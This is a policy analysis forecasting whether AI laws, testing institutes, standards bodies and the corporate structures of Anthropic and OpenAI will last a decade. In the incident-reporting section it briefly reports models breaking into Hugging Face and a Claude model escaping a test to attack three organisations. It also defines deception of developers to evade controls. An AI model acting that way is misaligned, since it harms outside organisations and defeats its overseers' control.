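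Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more computation to answer each request. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts, and a program can check the answers, ten independent attempts solve it about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). None of the four laws counts this computation. The state laws do count computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a trained model with further examples or rewards. The EU's Act also counts computation used to generate artificial training data, which matters because a small model can learn a lot from a larger one's output.

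A gap in the wording of the state laws makes this worse. They require a company's framework to cover only its frontier models, which they define solely by compute. A large developer could therefore train a very capable model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and leave it out of its framework.

Spending on AI is also pushing more models over the compute thresholds. Epoch AI counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, before the EU's duties had begun. A fixed threshold can thus cover many ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones. The revenue test reduces the number of ordinary models covered by exempting small companies, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that sell little. SB 53 says the definition should reach "well-resourced" developers, who do not always have high revenue.

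#### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. It can also apply the stricter rules to an individual model below the threshold because of the model's capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Regulators in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes in their yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. New York's regulator can also write regulations, but a regulation ordinarily cannot replace a number fixed by statute.

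This is a large improvement on the satellite power limits, which have no scheduled review and which only a world conference can change. One legislature can revise a compute threshold in a single session. Satellite operators also designed their links around the power limits, whereas nobody has built much around the 10²⁶ threshold. Some resistance is still likely. Companies just below a threshold will oppose lowering it, though companies well above it may want it lowered to cover their rivals.

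The current compute thresholds for deciding which developers the laws cover are unlikely to last ten years. The Commission will probably amend the EU's, because it can do so without a new law. State laws could well keep 10²⁶ even as capable models fall below it. California's response to its first reports will be the best early evidence of whether this will happen. If legislators ignore several recommendations in a row, the threshold could stay in law after it stops being useful, as the satellite limits did. The ten-year forecast would be wrong if the most dangerous abilities kept appearing only in models trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations.

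Laws are more likely to keep some kind of compute test than any particular threshold, because compute is the only measure available before training. That test may still become one of several.

### Publishing and following a safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes human control. The document must cover ten topics, including:

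- the levels of ability at which the company considers a model dangerous, and how it tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies at each level;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- the risks of using its own models inside the company, including that a model might get round oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The state can fine it for failing to follow its own framework.

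The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework but not for writing a weak one. A developer can usually remove an inconvenient safeguard if it publishes an explanation. The duty to explain still has some value, because employees, journalists and investors can compare each version of the framework with the last.

#### Stronger and weaker versions that failed

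SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire auditors every year. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it after legislators agreed to replace most of it with text close to California's law.

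An Illinois bill took the opposite approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced that February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report or agreed to follow the EU's requirements. This protection would have given companies something valuable to defend, much as American broadcasters defended their free licences. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, and companies would lose little if it were repealed.

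#### Does copying create coordination benefits?

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois used it as one. The framework duties in California and New York are nearly identical, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives a regulator slightly more to enforce. Illinois uses California's wording and also requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable.

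Companies save money when states adopt identical laws. For example, if a framework costs $2 million a year to maintain and adapting it to each additional state's rules costs another $500,000, complying in three states costs $2 million under identical laws and $3 million under different ones. With ten states, the figures are $2 million and $6.5 million. Each new state that copies the text therefore adds almost nothing to a company's costs, while a state that writes its own version meets more opposition. Legislators also save effort by borrowing definitions that companies have already accepted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard.

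This is weaker coordination than a shared distress frequency or a single root for internet names, because California's law would work just as well if New York's were quite different. New Yorkers can already read a framework published online for California, so New York's law mostly adds another regulator that can enforce the framework's promises.

Copying protects the duty against repeal, since opponents would have to win in three legislatures. It does less to protect the states' control over the duty, because Congress can replace three matching laws with one federal version more easily than it could replace three different ones, and companies would lose nothing they had paid for.

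The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories to write a safety and security framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce risk. The code therefore gives the regulator more information than the state laws do, but gives the public less. A developer can prepare most of the EU and state documents from the same internal work. Most leading American developers signed the code, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

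The duty to publish and follow a safety framework is likely to last ten years. It leaves the technical details open, as did the rule that coast stations had to accept every ship's messages. According to the findings in SB 53, the main developers had adopted such frameworks before any law required them, so they would gain little from repeal. The duty could become meaningless, though, if companies weakened their frameworks and regulators accepted every explanation.

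The safety framework duty would be less likely to last if Congress overrode the state laws without putting a similar duty in their place, or if a company persuaded a court that the laws compel speech. X won on that argument in 2024, when a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. The argument would be harder to win against the AI laws, because a safety framework is closer to ordinary product disclosure than a report on hate speech is. A first fine for breaking a framework would make the duty more secure by showing that companies must keep the promises they make in it.

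### Incident reports and outside audits

The states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words but set different deadlines for reporting one. Suppose a company's engineers notice strange behaviour on Monday 1 March and have enough facts by noon on Thursday 4 March to believe that an incident has occurred. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by noon on Sunday 7 March. California allows 15 days, until 19 March, if the company counts Thursday as the day of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

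New York's law covers any frontier model operating in the state, so nearly every large developer will have to meet its reporting deadline from January 2027. California's 15-day deadline will then matter little, since a company that has written a report for New York can send it to California the same day. The EU's code sets different deadlines for different harms, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

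The laws' definition of an incident limits the reporting duty more than the deadlines do. An incident generally requires death or bodily injury, unless the harm results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Two events in the summer of 2026 show how much these reporting rules leave out. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody reported any injuries. California probably could not have required a report of either event unless the models had deceived their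 developers as the laws describe. Both companies disclosed the events anyway, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they would do so again or that a less open company would.

#### Audits from 2028

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and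 a redacted copy.

The audit checks whether a company complies with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. Auditors already know how to check whether a company follows its written procedures, so this is easier to do well than certifying safety, but a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Other governments considered similar requirements. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a draft US House bill that would have required the leading laboratories to undergo two audits a year. The EU's code expects signatories to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, with exceptions.

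All three states allow a federal reporting rule to replace their own if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois has the strictest condition, because the federal rule must also require independent audits. This audit condition strengthens the state's position if a federal agency creates a voluntary scheme or a rule that leaves state law in place. It would not help against a federal law that expressly overrides SB 315, because Congress does not need Illinois's agreement.

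A separate proposal could make reporting harder to undo. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Reports would become more useful with each state that joined, because an office could compare incidents across companies and places. Copying the framework duty mostly lacks this kind of coordination benefit.

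#### Forecasts for reports and audits

The duty to report serious incidents is likely to last. It costs companies little in a normal year, governments have long required similar reports after aviation accidents and data breaches, and every harmful event gives legislators a reason to keep it. The definition of a serious incident is likely to widen after the first embarrassing case it fails to cover. California's separate 15-day limit will probably stop mattering in practice. The reporting duty would look less likely to last if, for several years, regulators received hardly any reports and did nothing with those they had.

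It is uncertain whether the audit requirement will last. If audits begin on time, auditors will hire specialists, developers will organise their records for inspection, and the new audit firms will have revenue to protect. None of this exists yet, so until 2028 almost nobody would lose anything they had already built if the requirement were repealed or delayed.

The EU's AI Act shows how vulnerable a rule is to delay before it takes effect. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission, citing missing technical standards, proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay. Illinois could face the same argument for delay in 2027 if few qualified auditors exist. Its audits would probably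 last if California or New York adopted an audit rule before then, or if the first reports appeared on schedule and found real problems, but a one-year postponement would be a strong sign that they won't.

### Who regulates

#### The European Commission

The AI Act makes the Commission, not national authorities, responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. This was a late choice, as the Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for such models and left most enforcement to member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct that companies would write themselves, with no penalties at first. The final Act left the details to a code but gave the Commission the power to fine companies.

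The Commission's powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, despite the delay to the high-risk rules. According to Stanciuc, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October about the summer break-ins and whether they had affected European organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

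Its case has a legal weakness because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk. That reading is somewhat persuasive, since a model that attacks outside organisations during a test has already harmed the public that the Act is meant to protect. But a court would have to read an express exemption narrowly, in the first case anyone has brought.

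Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) rightly calls this a first test. The result may matter more than much of the Act's text, just as the procedure for referring cases to the European Court of Justice mattered more than governments expected in 1957. If the Commission wins, its authority will extend into the labs. If it loses, the most dangerous period of a model's development may fall outside the law, and legislators will have to decide whether to reopen the Act.

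The Commission can also impose much larger fines than the American states. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3 per cent fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California, which would be mostly a public reprimand.

The Commission is likely to remain the EU's regulator of general-purpose models in 2036. Changing this would require a new law backed by Parliament and most member states, and national governments would have to build expertise they have so far left to the Commission. How strictly it will enforce the Act is less certain. Both companies under scrutiny are American, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. If the Commission dropped a strong case under trade pressure, that would support Krasner's view that rules follow power, even if the Act itself stayed the same.

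#### States or Congress

US states became the main regulators of frontier AI developers because Congress did not act. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California passed SB 53 that September. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called for a national framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025) and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

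The dispute is about pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since that order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its central argument. EPIC is right about the president, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. Its claim about agencies is too broad, since a federal agency can override state law when Congress has given it that power. But Congress has passed no general AI law that gives an agency this power.

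The most detailed attempt in Congress is the bipartisan House draft of June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would override state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and a safety group quoted by Roll Call said it did too little about advanced AI.

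The House draft's pre-emption of state laws would expire after three years, so opponents of state regulation would have to pass another law to extend it. That is better for the states than permanent pre-emption, but Congress has extended temporary pre-emption before. In 1998 it barred states for three years from taxing internet access, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. If Congress passed the draft's terms in mid-2027, pre-emption could last until mid-2030 and, depending on how broadly courts read "development", suspend Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

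States are building offices that will have reasons to defend their work. New York placed its regulator in the Department of Financial Services, which will charge large developers for its costs. The office gained its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November it opened registration, and the state's attorney general created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). These investments are small compared with satellites and cables, and a federal law could end them quickly. But states can point to working regulators when Congress debates whether anyone else should do the job.

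State action has support from both parties in at least one legislature, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan. Governor J. B. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. This suggests he might accept a good federal law, and the state laws already provide for federal substitutes. California's SB 53 also overrides local rules on the same subject, so the state has already accepted the argument for uniform rules where its own cities are concerned.

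In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democratic victories of November 2026 to bring a federal standard closer without ending the mixture of state laws. That seems right for the next two years, because any bill will still need support from both parties. Many Democrats want a national minimum that states can exceed, while the administration wants a national limit on what states can require.

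The outcome over ten years is uncertain. Five new Congresses will sit before December 2036, and any of them could pass a national law after an accident or a deal between the parties. Companies would support a law that replaced several regulators with a single agency. The states' role would become likely to last if Congress passed a minimum standard and explicitly let states go further, or if two or three more Congresses ended without a law while state offices grew. Their role would become unlikely to last if leading Democrats accepted pre-emption in return for federal audits, which the House draft already tried to offer. In that case the companies' duties could survive while the states lost the power to enforce them, much as Intelsat's satellites kept working after its members changed who controlled them.

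## AI bodies and company structures and how likely they are to last

Laws such as California's SB 53 work better if someone outside the companies can examine the models. Governments have set up several bodies for this since 2023, mostly by executive decision, so a minister or president can change them quickly. But Anthropic and OpenAI have written their control arrangements into charters and agreements that can be amended only with several parties' consent. As in the forecasts for the laws, an arrangement counts as lasting if it still exists in December 2036 and still affects what the leading developers do.

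### National testing bodies

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and the US Commerce Department announced an American one the same week. Their staff test how much a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can bypass its safeguards.

Both have since changed their names and some of their work. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute, which concentrates on crime and national security and leaves out bias and free speech. That June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella,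 2026). The American body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The name changes are a sign of conversion, in which new leaders turn an existing institution to their own purposes. Trump revoked the Biden order that had shaped the American institute's first tasks, but his administration kept the institute. A small team that could test models was useful even to officials who disliked its original purpose.

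#### Budget and legal basis

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In 2026 a new director of the American centre lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

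White House officials have meanwhile taken more control. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but a close tie to one administration is a risk to the centre's survival because the next may see it as a political office.

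Neither body has a statute of its own. The British institute is part of a government department, and ministers could close it without asking Parliament. The American centre depends on the Commerce Department's general powers and on yearly funding. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of the British budget. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

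A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee its funding or independence. The authorised funding would end four years before 2036. Congress often keeps funding agencies after their authorisation lapses, so the centre would probably survive, but each budget would give its critics a chance to oppose its funding.

### Access to models

The American and British institutes have access to unreleased models only because companies let them. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies before their release that year. In 2025, Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise, though it had not broken any law.

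The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a provider that refuses. Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

American policy still relies on consent. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order:

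- National security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".
- The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else receives them.
- Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get the models before the general public.

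The federation objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, check the assessments. This answers the most obvious objection, secrecy, since cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would also help the scheme last, because the centres would have contracts and expertise to defend.

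The trusted partners may do more for the order's survival than the testing. Early access to a powerful model lets a company find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers can use the same model. Companies with that advantage will resist losing it, and companies without it will ask to join, just as shipping companies wanted access to the largest network of coast stations. Developers would lose less if the order ended. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate pact, without explaining how the government would monitor it.

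Companies do benefit from testing, because government staff have classified knowledge about weapons that a developer cannot easily obtain, and a favourable result is good publicity. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money. But a company is least likely to agree to testing when it is in a hurry to release a model or expects a bad result. Kim points to the regulation of genetically modified crops, where a company could not sell its products until it supplied the evidence that governments required, so regulators did not depend on goodwill.

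The British institute is likely to last because it has a comparatively large budget and has already survived a change of governing party. It is uncertain whether it will still see the leading models before release while access depends on the developers' consent. The American centre's future is also uncertain, though some federal body will almost certainly be testing models in 2036, because the NSA and the armed forces need to know what the models can do. The forecast for both would improve if their governments made access a legal condition of release, and worsen if a leading developer refused access and suffered no consequences.

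#### The network of institutes

The founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, nine countries and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They run joint tests, for example to find out why two teams get different results from the same model. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

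Shared testing methods could create increasing returns. If ten institutes accept one another's tests, a developer can do the work once, and an eleventh institute has a reason to adopt the same methods. The network has not reached that point, since no member's law requires a company to have a test result from another member. It also has no treaty, and national governments can reassign the staff it relies on. Some technical cooperation will probably survive because it is cheap, but the network is unlikely to have much effect on developers in 2036 unless several governments start requiring tests.

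### United Nations bodies and summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

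The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the ITU's yearly AI for Good summit. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports that it will meet again in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly planned both meetings alongside existing UN events and asked the UN's existing staff to support the panel. Governments therefore did not have to negotiate a new organisation, but this left the panel and the dialogue with little money or authority of their own.

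Like the Internet Governance Forum, the dialogue cannot bind anyone, so it could easily still be meeting in 2036. But it is unlikely to pass the second half of the test, because developers can ignore a discussion among governments, and the United States, which has most of the leading companies, voted against the members of the panel that is supposed to inform the dialogue.

The panel's prospects are uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, became influential partly because governments used its reports in treaty negotiations. There are no AI treaty negotiations in which governments could use the AI panel's reports. Governments will have an early opportunity to strengthen the panel or let it decline when the UN's digital agreements are reviewed during the session that opens in September 2027.

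Leaders have also met at a series of summits outside the UN, in Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The series has no treaty or secretariat, so each host chooses the theme, which has moved from safety to "action" to "impact". The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. In this form the series is unlikely to last ten years. The promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks may last that long, because three American states later wrote similar duties into law, which made the promise hard to withdraw.

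In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. A treaty, a headquarters and many members would give it the features associated with long life in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Chinese support would also protect it, as American support protected Intelsat in its early years, but would make it hard for American companies to accept its rules. The organisation could therefore last and influence Chinese developers while American companies ignored it. It is unlikely to have a large effect on the leading developers as a whole unless the United States and China agree on something for it to administer.

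### The ITU's new tasks

Resolution 214, from the ITU's 2022 conference in Bucharest, gave the organisation its first general instructions on AI. Its Council asked for more work on AI, including helping the poorest countries with their AI policies, according to ITU (2025). In July 2026 the organisation started a focus group on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to work on digital identity and accountability.

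Governments added to this in Doha in November 2026. CircleID reports that their priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical training in developing countries. The size of the new mandate will be unclear until the Final Acts are public.

Governments are adding AI work to existing secretariats, as they did with radio in 1906. But ships needed the Telegraph Union's list of stations, and a rival list would have inconvenienced everyone, whereas nobody needs to file anything with the ITU before releasing a model. The ITU expects satellite filings to bring in 14.5 million Swiss francs a year. Its AI work brings in no comparable fee from people who need the service.

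Identifying AI agents is the task most like keeping the old list of stations. If a travel company's agent asks a bank's agent to take a payment, the bank needs to know whom the travel company's agent acts for and whether its authority is genuine. A common method for checking this becomes more useful with each company that adopts it. But companies have not waited for the ITU. Anthropic published a protocol for connecting agents to tools, and Google published one for connecting agents to each other. By the end of 2025 both companies had transferred their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The ITU may end up endorsing or supplementing what developers already use.

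The ITU's AI work is likely to continue to 2036, since the organisation is old, has nearly every country as a member and is good at finding new work. It is unlikely to affect the leading developers much unless governments require AI agents to carry an identity and name an ITU standard as the way to do it.

### Technical standards

Two committees write most of the formal AI standards. SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), began work in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts standards for the EU's AI Act.

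National delegations cast the formal votes, but the experts who write the drafts mostly come from organisations that can pay for their time. In early 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined JTC 21's membership and found that just over half worked for companies or consultancies, while about a tenth came from civil society groups. Company engineers know the systems best, so a committee without them would write worse standards. But questions such as how much bias is acceptable are also political, and a technical committee can settle them with little public attention.

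A standard is voluntary until a law refers to it. In the EU, the Commission asks the committee for a standard, the committee drafts it, national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's *Official Journal*. From that day, regulators presume that a company following the standard has met the legal duties it covers. A company may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

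The citation adds a legal advantage to the ordinary benefits of a common standard. Once most companies follow the text, consultants learn it, certifiers train staff to check it, and software makers build forms around it, so a company that prefers another method pays more to use that method. The citation also names a particular edition, so if the committee improves the standard, the new edition does not carry the presumption until the Commission cites it, and the old one can stay in use meanwhile. World Trade Organization rules add outside pressure by normally requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist.

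The European committee, JTC 21, missed the Commission's original target of April 2025 for its standards. Those standards cover high-risk uses, not the training of the most capable general-purpose models. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. Companies can be certified to it, but like an Illinois audit, the certificate covers a company's procedures, not the safety of its models.

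For frontier models, the EU relies on the code of practice until a cited standard replaces it. There is no deadline for that replacement, and the companies that signed the code have already arranged their work around it. The code could stay in place much longer than planned, as American oversight of ICANN did.

General AI management standards are likely to last through several editions once laws cite them. It is uncertain whether formal committees will write the standards that matter most to frontier developers. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but does not specify which to use. If a regulator or court started to treat one text as the measure of good practice, that text would quickly become hard to replace. Tests of dangerous abilities are poor candidates for formal standards, because models are improving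 too quickly for a test to stay useful during the years it takes to write a standard.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the company has five kinds of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
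|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trustees have no financial interest in the company and are chosen for expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust is meant to keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

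The founders' single Class F share controls the remaining board seats and most other shareholder decisions. Its votes grow as the company issues more stock, which keeps the founders at 50.1 per cent. If investors hold one billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004 million, and if the company issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 2,008 million. Because the share has no financial value of its own, the founders could sell or give away all their other stock and keep control.

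*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their Class F votes generally follow the proportions of the Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a merger, the founders' votes would split the same way and the merger would pass. Public shareholders would thus decide the questions that divided the founders.

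#### How the structure can change

Anthropic's founders lose control once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All seven were still there when Anthropic filed its prospectus, more than five years after they started the company. If each independently had an even chance of staying until 2036, there would be about a 77 per cent chance that at least three remained. If each had a 30 per cent chance of staying, that chance would be about 35 per cent. The true risk is harder to estimate because departures are not independent, since a quarrel or a scandal could remove several founders at once.

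The trust's power has no end date, but others can change it. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment ordinarily needs a proposal from the board and a majority of votes, and a class of shares can vote separately on a change that would harm its rights. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a similar protection in the charter before the listing, when converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders.

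Shareholders can override that protection. Anthropic explained in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

An override has a reasonable purpose, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and without an override nobody could stop a trust that went badly wrong from damaging the company. But founders and employees own a great deal of Anthropic stock, and the trust exists partly because stockholders may be tempted to put profit first. The override gives the final decision to people who have a conflict of interest that the trustees don't have.

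The trust's majority may also be weaker in practice than on paper, because a trust can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty, even if no one amends a document. Before the listing, the trust had filled three of its four seats on a board of seven. With three other directors and one vacancy, the board could divide evenly, and the chief executive would then break the tie.

Family control has lasted at some older companies but not at others. A family trust has elected most of the directors of *The New York Times* since the newspaper's shares became publicly traded in the late 1960s. The Bancroft family had similar control of Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, but sold the company to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007 for about $5 billion. Anthropic's trustees would gain nothing from such a sale, so they lack the Bancrofts' main motive. The founders would gain through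 their other shares, though much less if they had already given most of them away.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not sue under it. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to give up this status with an ordinary majority vote of its shareholders. The founders could supply the votes, but the board would have to propose the change first.

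The founders' control is likely to last ten years, and the trust is likely to survive in name. It is uncertain whether the trust will affect the company's decisions, because the public has not yet seen it oppose the founders on anything important. The best evidence that it does would be its directors blocking or delaying a profitable release and the founders accepting the decision. If the founders and employees used their override instead, the trust would be at most a formality.

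### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. The charter gave the directors the right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

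In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, the company dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The non-profit came close to losing control, since the company had a detailed alternative and a strong financial reason to adopt it.

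Under the structure agreed in October 2025, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26 per cent of the group and Microsoft about 27 per cent. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the group's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

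The foundation and the group had almost the same board members at first. Delaware's attorney general required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not sit on the group's board. The requirement is modest because most of the people judging whether the company is serving its mission can still be people who help to run it.

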